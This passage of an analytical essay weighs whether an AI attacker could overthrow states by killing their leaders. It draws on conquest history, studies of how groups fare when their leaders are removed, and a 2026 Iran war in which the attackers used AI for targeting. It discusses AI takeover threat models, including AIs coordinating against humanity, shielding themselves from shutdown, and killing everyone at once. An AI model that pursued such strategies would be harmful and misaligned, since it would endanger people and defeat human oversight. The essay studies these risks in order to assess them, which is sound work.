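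Kokotajlo has pointed to Japan as a case where such knowledge may have helped. The Dutch had warned Japan's government before an American fleet arrived in 1853 to force the country open, and Japan's ruler stayed well away from the visitors. Japan then modernised without being conquered. Kokotajlo does not claim that foreknowledge was the main reason, and Japanese unity or American restraint may have mattered more. Still, the example suggests that part of the conquistadors' advantage came from surprise, which a defender can reduce.

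In the discussion after Kokotajlo's talk, one participant noted that the Spaniards left most local power structures standing in the years just after the conquest. They did not speak the languages at first, so they worked through local elites and took over existing systems of tribute and forced labour. This complicates both readings, because the institutions that let a society carry on without its ruler can also carry on under a conqueror. But a conqueror who relies on them has to preserve them and keep many local officials willing to cooperate.

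Those officials may later change their minds. Manco Inca escaped from the Spaniards and rebelled in 1536. According to Kokotajlo, his forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake Cuzco, and he retreated as his followers lost heart. His successors held a small independent state in the mountains until 1572, so the Spanish did not gain complete control until forty years after they captured Atahualpa.

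Kokotajlo calls the rebellion partly successful but emphasises that the Spaniards kept their hold on Peru even while fighting a civil war among themselves. The Aztecs also learned quickly. Townsend describes how they made longer spears to use against horsemen, steered their canoes in zigzags so that guns could not follow them, and lured two Spanish boats into shallow water and captured them. Both peoples adapted between battles, as the optimist would expect, but they still lost.

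Kokotajlo's choice of cases may also be biased, since spectacular conquests are easier to remember than failed expeditions. He replies that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, so he hasn't left out a string of failures against similar states. Asked at his talk about conquistadors who failed, he guessed that between six and twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. He added that Pizarro and Cortés had nearly ended the same way. That makes it harder to say how much of their success was skill, and three victories by commanders from neighbouring countries within a few decades are a small sample.

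The pessimist can reasonably cite the conquistador cases against the assumption that an attacker must start out strong. The cases are weaker evidence that removing a leader brings down a state, since only Peru comes close to showing that. Even there, the Spaniards needed soldiers and local partners to complete the conquest after capturing the emperor.

### Two arguments that do not need decapitation

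Some pessimists think an AI could win without specifically targeting leaders. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argues in the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AIs of roughly human ability could win by sheer numbers. He deliberately does not assume that they would be much cleverer than people.

His argument starts from the fact that training an AI system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Drawing on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he assumes that training the first human-level system takes about 10^30 calculations, and that running it takes about 10^14 calculations per second. The computers used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running some 300 million copies for a year each. That many copies would equal roughly 6 percent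 of the world's 5 billion or so people of working age. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, or find ways to run more copies on the same machines.

The figure is rough. If each copy took ten times as much computing power to run and nothing else changed, there would be 30 million copies, though Karnofsky notes that using the report's central estimates throughout would give a higher number than his. His assumptions about what the copies do matter more. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that they all want to overthrow humanity and that they coordinate with one another, including the AIs that people are relying on for help. He also expects them to find a way to protect themselves from being switched off. If AIs in different companies or countries worked against each other, or if people shut down enough computers early on, the number of copies would matter much less.

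Good successors would protect a government less against an AI population like this. The government could replace its president within the hour and still be the weaker side in every contest over money, research and weapons. The AIs might also take over much of the office work of governing, which air forces can't do, though they would still need robots or people to hold territory. The historical record is still useful if Karnofsky is right, because loyalty and local initiative would still matter somewhat. A contest for resources takes time, during which people could organise, defect or fight back.

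Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument leaves no time for any of this. His *AGI Ruin* (2022), published by MIRI, the AI-risk research institute he founded, says that losing to a sufficiently capable AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dying "within the same second". The argument assumes that an intelligent enough AI with even a moderate ability to affect the outside world could gain overwhelming power that no longer depended on human infrastructure. It also assumes that the AI could prepare without anyone stopping it, and that nothing in its goals would lead it to spare us.

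Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later made the case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which has a chapter called "We'd Lose". Soares said in an interview with Clearer Thinking that if AIs did not care about people and were using the world's resources for their own ends, people would tend to die as a side effect. A review in Lawfare calls it an open question whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

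If an AI could kill everyone at once, as Yudkowsky supposes, the history of decapitation is irrelevant. Every structural limit depends on people who survive the attack, and there would be no successors and nobody left to rally, however good the state's institutions were. Neither Hosmer's cases against the argument nor the conquistadors' in its favour would count, because most of the target society survived the first blow in all of them. The dispute is then about whether an AI could acquire the ability to kill everyone at once, which the history of leadership attacks cannot settle.

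The premise is demanding, because an attack that killed nearly everyone, or that took weeks, would leave survivors who could react. The RAND team also points out that the AI would need some way to keep running afterwards. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that killing everyone could amount to suicide for the AI. AI systems need a working power grid and new chips about every five to seven years. Making the chips takes a global supply chain, and much of the essential knowledge exists only in engineers' minds. An AI could try to learn all this first, but it would need to test its skills in practice, and people are more likely to notice an AI running its own chip factories than one lying about its intentions.

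This reply assumes that the AI wants to survive because it has long-term goals, and it conflicts with Yudkowsky's assumption that the AI would first have made itself independent of human infrastructure. The disagreement is therefore largely about the order of events, and the AI Impacts objection fails if independence comes first. But an AI that seizes power while it still needs people to run power stations and make chips has a strong reason to keep them alive and working. It would then face much the same problem as the Spaniards in Peru, who had to govern through people who might one day rebel.

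## What happens when the leader is actually removed

Several researchers have studied the effects of removing leaders by comparing what followed large numbers of attempts to kill or capture them. Most studied terrorist groups and insurgencies, which lose their leaders to enemies far more often than states do. Jordan concluded that removing leaders rarely works and may backfire, while Johnston and the political scientist Bryan Price concluded that it helps considerably. They disagree partly about what counts as success and partly about what to compare a decapitated group with.

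### Why a simple count misleads

Jordan's 2009 article, *When Heads Roll*, examined 298 incidents of leadership targeting from 1945 onward, according to University of Chicago Magazine's *Rethinking the rolling heads*. She counted a decapitation as successful if the group collapsed within two years. The Dish's *Cutting The Head Off The Snake* (2011) reports that 53 percent of the groups that lost leaders fell apart, compared with 70 percent of those that did not. At face value, losing a leader made a group 17 percentage points less likely to collapse. Jordan also warned that the surviving groups may become more lethal when younger and more radical leaders take over, as Wilson Quarterly (2010) reports.

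Governments put most effort into removing the leaders of groups that worry them, so these percentages don't show that decapitation keeps groups alive. Johnston notes in the Belfer Center policy brief *The Effectiveness of Leadership Decapitation in Combating Insurgencies* that states often target leaders when a campaign has reached a stalemate or when the militants are especially threatening. Such groups would probably outlast the average even if nobody targeted their leaders. The groups that governments leave alone likely include many that were too weak to be worth targeting and broke up by themselves.

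Timing distorts the comparison too. A group that dissolves after six months may never give the police time to find its leader, so it enters the count as a collapse without decapitation. A group that lasts thirty years has thirty years in which to lose a leader. Long life makes decapitation more likely, and a simple count can make it look as though decapitation produced the long life. (Epidemiologists, who meet the same problem in drug studies, call it immortal time bias.)

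### Comparing deaths with near misses

A better comparison would keep the circumstances of the attempt the same and change only whether the leader survived. Nobody can run that experiment, but chance sometimes comes close to it. On 8 November 1939 Hitler left a Munich beer hall about thirteen minutes before a bomb exploded near where he had been speaking. Had he talked a little longer, he would probably have died, and Germany's politics and the war up to that moment would have been the same. If chance decides many attempts in this way, researchers can use the failures to estimate what would have happened after the successes had those leaders lived. The method also deals with the timing problem, because every government or group in the comparison had lasted until somebody attacked its leader.

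In their 2009 paper *Hit or Miss?*, the economists Jones and Olken applied this method to assassination attempts against national leaders between 1875 and 2004. They found that successful assassinations of autocrats led, on average, to sustained moves toward democracy. A country was about 13 percentage points more likely to transition to democracy after an autocrat's assassination than after a failed attempt. Successful attempts also affected the intensity of small-scale conflicts.

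This is the only one of the main studies to cover heads of state, and it offers evidence for both readings. One death can change how a country is governed for years, which counts against the view that individual leaders hardly matter. But a country that becomes more democratic still has a government, an army and tax collectors, so an attacker who wanted the state to stop functioning would have failed. And if assassination adds only 13 points to the chance of a transition, most autocracies must have continued without one. That fits the earlier finding that most regimes remain intact in the year after a dictator dies in office.

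Johnston applied the near-miss comparison to insurgencies, using 118 attempts from 90 counterinsurgency campaigns between 1975 and 2003. He compared years in which a government removed a top insurgent leader with years in which it tried and failed. After a success, the campaign was 27 percentage points more likely to end that year, and the government was 32 points more likely to win. These effects are large, since the average campaign had about a 9 percent chance of ending in a given year and a 5 percent chance of ending in a government victory. Insurgents also killed fewer people and made fewer attacks after losing a leader, though this became clear only when Johnston allowed for differences between regions and between methods of attack.

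Johnston also compared successful and failed attempts with similar years in which the government made no attempt. Successful removals raised the chance of a government victory by about 29 percentage points, while failed attempts had an effect close to zero. This suggests that the gap between successes and failures arose because removing leaders helped governments, rather than because failed attempts hurt them, for example by killing bystanders and angering the public. Johnston calls these results more speculative, because governments do not choose at random when to make an attempt.

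The method works only if luck largely decides which attempts succeed. Johnston tested this by checking whether successes and failures differed in type of government, national wealth, population, size of the armed forces, elevation and distance from the capital. They looked similar, except perhaps in population. But none of these variables measures who was winning at the time. About a third of the attempts took place in combat, and an army that is overrunning the rebels' last positions is more likely both to kill their leader and to win the war that year. Johnston's list of successful removals includes Velupillai Prabhakaran, the leader of the Tamil Tigers, whom Sri Lankan troops killed in 2009 in the final days of a war they had all but won.

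Another of Johnston's results strengthens this suspicion. Killing a leader raised the chance of victory by about 37 points, but capturing one raised it by only about 7, too little to distinguish from no effect. If the leader's absence were all that mattered, capture should work nearly as well as killing. Johnston suggests that a leader's death does more damage to morale and capacity. Another possible explanation is that leaders tend to die in battles their side is already losing. His estimate barely changed when he compared attempts made by the same method, so at least part of the effect is probably real, but 30 points may be somewhat too high.

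### How long groups last without their leaders

*Targeting Top Terrorists*, a 2012 article by Price, examines whether terrorist groups that lose their leaders end sooner. Price studied 207 groups from 65 countries that were active between 1970 and 2008. Nearly all had carried out at least four attacks, at least one of them fatal, so he left out groups that had never posed much of a threat. He counted 204 occasions on which a government killed or captured a group's top leader or leaders.

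Price used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to compare how long patients live under different treatments. The method estimates how likely each group still active at a given age is to end next. A group counts as decapitated only from the year it loses its leader, which removes the timing distortion in a simple count. Price found that decapitated groups were between 3.6 and 6.7 times as likely to end as other groups, depending on whether he assumed the effect lasted one year, two years or indefinitely.

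Losing its leader in its first year made a group nearly nine times as likely to end. That multiple falls by about 7 percent with each further year of age, halving in roughly ten years. Price's formula still gives a doubled risk at twenty years, but he thinks decapitation may have no effect by then.

These multiples apply to a small yearly risk, so the resulting risk is often still modest. Only 40 of the 131 groups that lost a leader, or about 30 percent, ended within two years.

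Price's data have another selection problem, since badly run groups may be more likely both to lose their leaders and to collapse. He therefore looked at leaders who had died of illness or in accidents, which have little to do with how well a group is run. Their groups were about 2.5 times as likely to end as others. This is evidence that losing a leader itself harms a group, but it comes from fewer than twenty deaths and is statistically weak. None of those groups ended in the year the leader died. Groups whose leaders resigned or were forced out also ended sooner, though a group that throws out its leader may already be falling apart.

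### How far definitions explain the disagreement

Suppose a government has a 5 percent chance of defeating an insurgency this year, and killing the insurgents' leader raises that to 35 percent. Johnston would count this sevenfold increase as a large effect. A researcher who asks only whether the insurgency collapsed will record a failure in about two cases out of three. Much of the apparent conflict between Johnston and Jordan comes from this difference in what they measure. Jordan is right that groups usually survive the loss of a leader in the short run, but the loss can still hurt them, as Johnston argues. Johnston too says that decapitation is no "silver bullet". Price objects that Jordan's two-year test is too strict, and compares it to dismissing chemotherapy because patients feel worse at first.

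The researchers also disagree about the direction of the effect, which definitions alone don't explain. Price's totals show the opposite of Jordan's, with 71 percent of decapitated groups having ended by 2008, compared with 58 percent of the rest. Much of this difference probably comes from the choice of groups. Minor groups often dissolve before anyone removes their leaders, so including many of them raises the collapse rate among groups that weren't decapitated. Price excluded most of these groups.

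Jordan (2012) praised the rigour of both articles in *Article Review 15* but disputed what they had shown. She pointed out that Johnston included insurgent groups whether or not they attacked civilians, so some of the organisations he studied were different from hers. He and Price also counted only top leaders, whereas she included senior figures below them. Jordan thought this might make decapitation look more successful in Johnston's results, since an insurgency may depend on its top leader more than on anyone else. She added that it matters whether a group had already lost many of its senior people before the leader fell. If it had, some of the apparent effect of the leader's death is the cumulative effect of many losses.

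Her objection to using near misses as a comparison is less convincing. She argued that testing decapitation as a strategy requires a comparison with groups that never lost a leader, and that a group whose leader escapes one attempt may have lost other leaders earlier. The second point is fair, but comparing decapitated groups with groups that nobody attacked brings back the selection problems that near misses avoid. Johnston also made a version of that comparison, using years without any attempt.

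Jordan also doubted that a leader's removal could explain a collapse ten years later, because so much else would have happened by then. This is a good reason to distrust Price's most open-ended estimate, though he also found an effect within the year of the removal. She and Price agree that decapitation does little to groups more than about twenty years old. Johnston, by contrast, found larger effects in campaigns that had lasted longer than ten years, but he had only 27 observations of such campaigns. Jordan suspected that a finer division by age would have changed his result.

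Near misses are the best available evidence on whether removing a leader changes what happens next, and they indicate that it often does. Jordan's counts are a better guide to what an attacker should expect from any particular removal, and by those counts the group will probably still exist two years later.

In her 2019 book, which covers more than 1,000 removals of leaders in 180 groups, she turned to why some groups survive and others don't. She found that larger groups and religious groups were more resilient. She attributed survival, including al-Qaeda's, to bureaucracy, popular support and an ideology that doesn't depend on the leader. Tankel's *No Silver Bullets* introduces a discussion of the book by three other scholars, who admired it but raised problems that matter here.

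One of them, Megan Stewart, noted that most of the 1,000 removals came from just nine organisations, many of them Islamist or separatist. These groups may have become resilient because repeated government attacks taught them to protect their leaders and plan for succession. In that case, their ideology would matter less than their experience of being attacked. Stewart also observed that bureaucracy, large size and public services are typical of insurgencies that hold territory. She took the book to show that insurgencies survive decapitation better than small, clandestine terrorist cells.

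Another, Craig Whiteside, challenged the data on attacks. Jordan's figures include only five attacks by al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2006, but Whiteside had collected 1,104 statements the group issued that year, over 90 percent of which claimed at least one attack. He thought better figures would have strengthened her case. In June 2006 American forces killed the group's founder, Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, a controversial foreigner. His followers replaced him with a little-known Iraqi bureaucrat, standardised the way they chose leaders, and began turning the organisation into what became the Islamic State. Johnston's list of successful removals includes Zarqawi's, even though a worse enemy followed.

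### From armed groups to states

Johnston's numbers give a rough estimate of what an attacker could gain from better aim. Governments removed the leader in 39 percent of his attempts, and a removal raised the chance of victory that year by about 30 percentage points, so the average attempt added about 12. An attacker who never missed would add the full 30. More than half of the possible benefit was therefore lost to failed attempts, which supports the pessimist reading. But even with perfect aim, the government would fail to win that year in about two out of three campaigns. This calculation assumes that Johnston's estimate is accurate and that the leaders who escaped mattered as much as those who did not.

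Whether these figures apply to states depends on why armed groups are vulnerable. Terrorist groups are violent, secret and held together by shared values, and Price thinks each trait makes a leader harder to replace. Members of a secret group avoid writing down how it works, because the documents could help the police. Leaders who fear a coup avoid training a deputy. Abimael Guzmán, who led the Shining Path in Peru, prepared nobody to replace him, and his capture in 1992 crippled the group's attempt to take power. Drug cartels are also violent and secret, but they are organized around profit, which attracts a steady supply of new bosses. The cocaine trade continued after Colombian forces, working with the Americans, killed Pablo Escobar in 1993.

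By this reasoning, a state should usually be harder to decapitate than a terrorist group. Most governments publish their procedures, pay their officials and can openly appoint a new minister. Jordan doubts that terrorist groups are as distinctive as Price claims, since some keep records and pay their members, but her own findings support the same conclusion, because the groups she found hardest to destroy were those most like governments. The obvious exception is a dictatorship whose ruler, like Guzmán, has refused to prepare a successor.

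But if groups become resilient by surviving repeated attacks, as Stewart suggests, a government that has never lost its leadership to an enemy may have succession rules that seem sound but have never been tested in an attack. A single attack that was severe enough would give the government no chance to learn from it.

The attackers in these studies also had soldiers and police, which the AI attacker initially lacks. In every campaign Johnston studied, a government was already using such forces against the group when its leader was removed, and could exploit the loss. Johnston expects decapitation to work better within a wider campaign than alone. His 30 points are thus the effect of removing a leader while a government keeps fighting the group, and the effect would probably be smaller for an attacker without forces to do that.

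Other differences make the same figures too low. Nearly all the removals left most of the leader's colleagues alive and free to choose a replacement. Even al-Qaeda and its affiliates, among the most heavily targeted organisations in Jordan's data, suffered only about one removal a month, spread over many countries (288 between 1995 and 2016). Nobody can work out the effect of a parallel attack by adding up the effects of single removals. If a group survives its leader's death because a deputy takes over, killing the deputy on the same day might do far more damage than either death alone. But it might make little difference if local units already run themselves. The 2026 war on Iran, in which the attackers killed much of the country's senior leadership, is closer to the imagined case than anything in these datasets, but it is a single case.

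There is no direct evidence about attacks on many states at once, but one of Price's minor findings hints at why their effects might differ from those of an attack on one state. Terrorist groups with allies were up to 52 percent less likely to end than groups without them, which he attributes to shared resources and information and to coordinated attacks. States similarly help each other. Foreign governments can recognise a new leader, lend money, pass on intelligence or shelter a cabinet in exile, as Britain did for the Dutch in 1940. If the same attack disabled those governments too, each state would have to recover alone. We can only guess how much that would matter, since armed groups and states depend on their allies for different things.

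The studies also measure time too coarsely to capture some effects an AI attacker might seek. Johnston and Price recorded events by the year, so if a group lost its leader in March, spent six weeks in confusion and recovered by May, their data would show only that it had survived. Yearly data are reasonable for judging a government's campaign against an insurgency, but they would miss a few days of paralysis, which might be all an AI attacker wanted.

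## The 2026 war on Iran as a test

Iran lost about forty senior figures on the morning of 28 February 2026, and reporters followed what its government did next almost day by day. The attackers, Israel and the United States, used AI to help find targets. The case is a useful test because the attackers greatly reduced three of the five usual causes of failure: poor intelligence, sequential strikes, and surviving communications.

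### The strikes of June 2025 and February 2026

Israel had tried something similar on a smaller scale eight months earlier. On 13 June 2025 it opened a twelve-day war against Iran's nuclear programme by attacking many Iranian military commanders at once. The dead included Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who led the aerospace force of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the military organisation that protects the clerical regime. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran’s leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform*, officials had also considered striking Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei and his closest advisers before that war. They set the idea aside because Israel and the United States had agreed to put the nuclear programme first.

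Iran replaced its dead commanders and kept fighting until the ceasefire. It then had eight months to prepare for another attack. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, cites an Israeli journalist's report that by December 2025 Iran had rebuilt its stock of heavier missiles to around 2,000. Khamenei and other senior officials reportedly also planned who would run the country if he were killed.

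The second attack came in daylight. AP's *How CIA tracked Iranian leaders for months ahead of attacks* (2026) quotes an Israeli military official as saying that three strikes hit three places within a minute, killing Khamenei and some 40 senior figures. The official said speed was critical because survivors of the first strike would otherwise have fled. The dead included the commander of the IRGC, the defence minister and the secretary of the Defence Council. American and Israeli forces carried out nearly 900 strikes in the first twelve hours, some of them on IRGC command posts.

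The United States began the war with operations in space and cyberspace. According to NPR's *Old-school tricks and AI tech are weapons in the Iran war* (2026), General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said these operations had disrupted communications and sensors and left Iran "without the ability to see, coordinate, or respond effectively".

All three limits were much weaker than in the 1991 campaign against Iraq, but none had disappeared. The attackers had good enough intelligence to learn that a meeting of Iran's leaders had moved from the evening to the morning, and they brought the attack forward. They also benefited from the leaders' mistake of meeting above ground in central Tehran, even though negotiations had broken down, a large American force had assembled nearby, and there were bunkers beneath the compound. Four weeks later, Israeli officials still could not explain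 why the leaders had done this. Khamenei's son Mojtaba was also at the compound. He was seriously injured but survived, partly because he had stepped into an adjoining garden, and he became the next supreme leader.

Only the opening blow was a parallel attack. By late March the Israeli military counted more than 250 other senior officials killed besides Khamenei. Even if that total includes everyone who died on the first morning, over 200 of them died during the following four weeks, when Iran could appoint replacements between strikes. The pace was still extraordinary compared with the roughly one removal a month in Jordan's data for al-Qaeda and its affiliates. (The Israeli figure comes from one side in the war, and its definition of a senior official may be generous.)

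Communications are the hardest of the three to judge. Caine's description suggests near-paralysis, but the Institute for the Study of War recorded 20 missile barrages against Israel on the first day. Iran also launched missiles and drones at American bases in six other countries. One Israeli correspondent put the day's total at 170 ballistic missiles. The institute judged the response much weaker than in June 2025 and thought the attacks on launchers and command posts were working. But Iran's forces could still act, perhaps because their provincial commands had authority to do so alone. The regime shut down nearly all internet access itself, probably to stop people from organising protests, so the attackers did not cause every communications outage.

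### What AI did in the war

According to published accounts, AI helped sort intelligence and recommend targets. Israeli officials told the Inquirer about a new, classified platform that searched very large datasets for clues to where Iran's leaders were and how they behaved. Raz Zimmt, an Iran specialist who once served in Israeli military intelligence, said AI had let Israel use data it had always been able to get but could not previously process.

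American forces used the Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform from the software company Palantir. In the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, US Air Force Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan describes how Maven combined intelligence from many sources to identify and rank targets, while Anthropic's model Claude added a further layer of reasoning. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, said that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first day and more than 13,000 in 38 days.

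It is hard to tell how much AI contributed to the killing of Iran's leaders. Israel had spent decades building an organisation for such killings and had recruited informants inside the regime. The CIA had followed the leaders' movements for months. Omer Benjakob, a reporter for the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, told NPR only that Israel had used, or very likely used, advanced data processing that a layperson would call AI. Most of the more specific claims come from officials who spoke anonymously and may have had reasons to make their tools sound formidable.

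AI did not prevent a terrible error on the first day of the war. A strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, near an IRGC naval base that was also under attack. It killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, according to the Newsweek analysis *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). US officials have confirmed American involvement to several news organisations, whose reports blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation by late November, so it remains unclear how much each of these causes contributed.

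People made such errors before they had AI. In 1988 the overwhelmed crew of an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often result from false assumptions that nobody challenges. He said AI can speed up these errors if it merely copies how militaries already work.

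Minab matters to the sorting test because it shows that the attackers' information was far from perfect. Faster analysis helps little when a record is out of date and nobody checks it. A superhuman system would presumably check its records more carefully, but it would have less reason to care about such a mistake if civilian deaths did not matter to it.

In July, Cooper reportedly told Washington that American forces had mostly exhausted their list of targets in Iran, yet the regime was still in power and still fighting. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that militaries were using these systems mainly to produce as many valuable targets as possible, and that the systems did not address whether hitting more targets faster would win the war. He thought leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

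### Eight days between supreme leaders

On the evening of 28 February, the Institute for the Study of War could not tell who was ruling Iran. The constitution assigned the supreme leader's duties to an interim council made up of the president, the head of the judiciary and a jurist from the Guardian Council, which vets laws and candidates, until the Assembly of Experts, a body of senior clerics, chose a successor. The president and the head of the judiciary had both survived, and the interim council was in place the next day.

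In early March Israel bombed the assembly's headquarters in Qom, when dozens of members were expected to be there to discuss the succession. They were meeting online instead, and none of them was hurt. An Israeli defence official later said the strike was meant to prevent the meeting, not to kill the members. If so, it still failed, and Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026) dates the announcement of Mojtaba Khamenei's selection to 8 March, eight days after his father's death.

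This sequence gives a rough estimate of how long a decapitated government stays confused, which yearly data can't provide. Iran's forces fired back within hours, so an attacker who needed a week in which no Iranian unit could shoot would not have got it. The country had a lawful interim leadership within about a day and a permanent leader within eight days.

But firing missiles at Israel and American bases was Iran's most predictable response. Its forces had done so eight months earlier and already knew who the enemy was. The case is much less informative about whether a leaderless government could quickly make an unfamiliar decision, such as whether to shut down computer systems that its own ministries relied on. A day of uncertainty about who was in charge might be enough for an attacker who only needed to prevent such a decision.

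The killings continued after the succession. On 17 March Israel killed Ali Larijani, the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council and one of the men Khamenei had reportedly considered to run the country in an emergency. Al-Monitor's *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war* (June 2026) says he was probably the regime's biggest loss after Khamenei, but that Iran replaced its leaders quickly and kept fighting. The Inquirer reported at the end of March that the replacements were often more militant than their predecessors. Even senior Israeli officials described the regime as battered but stable, and said it felt triumphant.

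Mojtaba Khamenei seems to have done little governing at first. One Israeli official said he made decisions "from time to time", and his protectors kept him largely isolated. By mid-June he had still not appeared in public. According to Azizi, his position had improved by December. But for several weeks Iran fought two much stronger militaries under a supreme leader who was injured and hard to reach. This fits Pape's view that national leaders personally direct little of a war. The regime still went to some trouble to fill the office within days, which suggests that the office mattered for a reason other than giving orders.

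### Harder leaders and a short-lived deal

Whether the attack failed depends on the aim. The Institute for the Study of War reported that the United States and Israel wanted to topple the Islamic Republic, prevent it from getting a nuclear weapon, and destroy its missiles and navy. Cooper said that American forces achieved their military objectives in less than forty days by reducing Iran's ability to threaten the region. President Donald Trump said in March that regime change had already happened, because the leaders were "all very different than the ones we started off with". That is true if replacing leaders counts as regime change, but the same constitutional system was still running the country, and the new leaders proved no easier to deal with.

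*Tehran is a Different Beast Now* (Bucy, 2026) gives the fullest explanation of why. Bucy, a former CIA analyst, argues that the killings removed the more cautious elder Khamenei and moved power towards the military hardliners around Mojtaba Khamenei, who favour more aggressive tactics. In Bucy's account, the survivors see themselves as "dead men walking" and have concluded that restraint gains them little and that the regime can survive only if attacking it becomes too damaging for the attacker. Bucy admits that working out what Iran's leaders really think is often more a matter of judgement than of science.

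Some Western observers think instead that the regime can't make peace because it is angry, divided and without a real leader. If they are right, the killings removed the people who could have agreed to terms, which is the danger implied by Hosmer's account of coercion. Bucy disagrees, and thinks that Iran is following a fairly coherent strategy and that public quarrels have always been part of its politics.

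There is some evidence for each view. Somebody in Tehran could still make a deal. Iran agreed to a two-week ceasefire in early April and later extended it, and in mid-June it signed a 14-point memorandum with the United States. According to ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026), the memorandum reopened the Strait of Hormuz, ended an American naval blockade and offered Iran relief from oil sanctions. These terms included substantial American concessions. But some Iranians opposed the deal. According to Salem (2026), in *Iran's hardliners warn of a 'coup' as US truce comes under pressure*, mourners at Ali Khamenei's funeral in July chanted "death to the compromiser" at President Masoud Pezeshkian as he walked beside the coffin.

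By then the agreement was breaking down. In late June the United States bombed Iran over an alleged drone attack on a merchant ship, and the IRGC fired at American bases in Kuwait and Bahrain. After a larger exchange on 8 July, Trump declared the ceasefire over. Ten days later Iran stopped carrying out its side of the memorandum, and the 60 days set aside for negotiating a permanent settlement ended on 17 August without one. In late August, *After six months, the Iran war has reached its endgame* (Nakhoul, 2026) called the result a costly stalemate. Iran's government was under economic siege but held power and believed time was on its side.

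Decapitation may not have caused all of this. Iran also faced thousands of air strikes, a blockade and open calls for its overthrow, any of which might have strengthened its hardliners. Ali Khamenei was 86, so Iran would probably have needed a new leader soon anyway. But killing the leadership did not produce the more pliable successor that a coercive attack needs, at least in the first nine months.

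In November, American officials discussed another round of killings in Iran. Hürriyet Daily News' *US mulls high-profile assassinations in Iran* summarises an NBC report in which supporters argued that this could help end the war by showing that Washington could kill Iranian leaders at will. Opponents warned of retaliation against American officials. DePetris (2026) objected in *Targeting Iran's leaders will create a more dangerous regime* that the war's first weeks had already tested the theory that killing experienced leaders would weaken the regime until it had to sue for peace.

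The war still had no settlement at the start of December. On 4 December Iran's top security official called the country's seven conditions for reopening the Strait of Hormuz non-negotiable, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*. The United States was again blockading Iranian ports, and Trump said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes after forming a new government.

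### How each side reads the case

The war was about as favourable a test of decapitation as history is likely to provide. The attackers killed the supreme leader and dozens of his most important subordinates in about a minute, and went on killing their replacements for a month. They had AI, control of the air and huge stocks of weapons. But the Iranian state kept its constitution, its chain of command and its ability to fight. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, concludes that strategic air power failed again, even with the help of AI. On this reading, the attackers removed most of their own limits but were still limited by how Iran was organised.

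A pessimist has several replies, and they are not equally strong.

Most importantly, the war tested much faster targeting without testing much better strategy, because people used AI only as a tool. Human leaders chose the aims and the strategy, and the systems mostly helped them find more targets. If Feldstein is right, nobody was using AI to work out the key question of how destroying targets would lead to a different government. A superhuman attacker would plan the whole campaign. It might notice on the first day, rather than in the fifth month, that a target list was irrelevant to its goal, and it might spare, bribe or deceive some of the officials whom Israel killed.

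The attackers also removed only part of the leadership. They missed the eventual successor and the assembly that chose him, and the president and the head of the judiciary survived and formed an interim government. A more complete first strike might have left Iran for some time with no lawful way to choose a new leader. But the regime lost perhaps six times as many officials over the next month as on the first morning, and still filled their posts. That does not prove it could have replaced all of them at once, because new appointees still had colleagues to appoint and advise them.

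The lack of an invasion explains much of the failure in Iran. Neither Israel nor the United States invaded, although invasion had the best record in Hosmer's cases, and the uprising that might have taken the place of an army never came. Pessimists can also point to this, but it is a weak reason to fear an AI attacker, which would begin without an army too. Two states with large armed forces could not gain control of Iran by killing its leaders from the air, so an AI without troops would have the same difficulty until it found people or machines to act for it.

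Finally, Iran was unusually well prepared. It had fought the same enemies the year before, had given its provincial commands authority to act alone, and had discussed who would succeed Khamenei. It had also already replaced a supreme leader, in 1989. A government that has never planned for losing its leaders might do much worse. Even so, other governments can copy Iran's preparations, most of which were organisational rather than technological.

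### How much weight one case can bear

The war refutes the simplest version of the pessimist reading, that states have survived decapitation only because attackers could not reach their leaders. The attackers reached Iran's leaders, and the state survived. This shows that a state can survive such an attack, but we can't infer from one case how often states would.

The more Iran's special circumstances explain its regime's survival, the weaker that survival is as evidence about other countries. Suppose, as a made-up example, that before the war someone considered two views equally likely. The first is that regimes like Iran's collapse four times out of five when an attacker kills their top leaders at once, and the second is that they collapse only one time in five. Seeing the regime survive should raise that person's confidence in the second view from 50 percent to 80 percent. But suppose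 both views are adjusted for Iran's preparation and the lack of an invasion, so that the regime's chance of surviving is 50 percent under the first and 90 percent under the second. Its survival should then raise confidence in the second view only to about 64 percent.

The outcome is not final either. Bucy thinks differences among Iran's new leaders could become serious if the regime survives for a few more years. A long blockade may also wear down the elite support that Toprani and Prochnicki think keeps regimes in power. If the regime collapsed in 2028, historians would argue about whether the killings had caused it, much as Jordan and Price argue about terrorist groups that end years after losing their leaders.

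Killing about forty leaders almost simultaneously, with AI speeding up the work, did not bring down a prepared state of some ninety million people within nine months or stop it from fighting back the same day. This case gives much less guidance about an attacker who could remove the successors, and the people entitled to choose them, in the first strike. In Iran, that would have meant reaching most of an assembly of 88 clerics, who could choose a leader without meeting in the same building.

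## Finding every leader and striking at once

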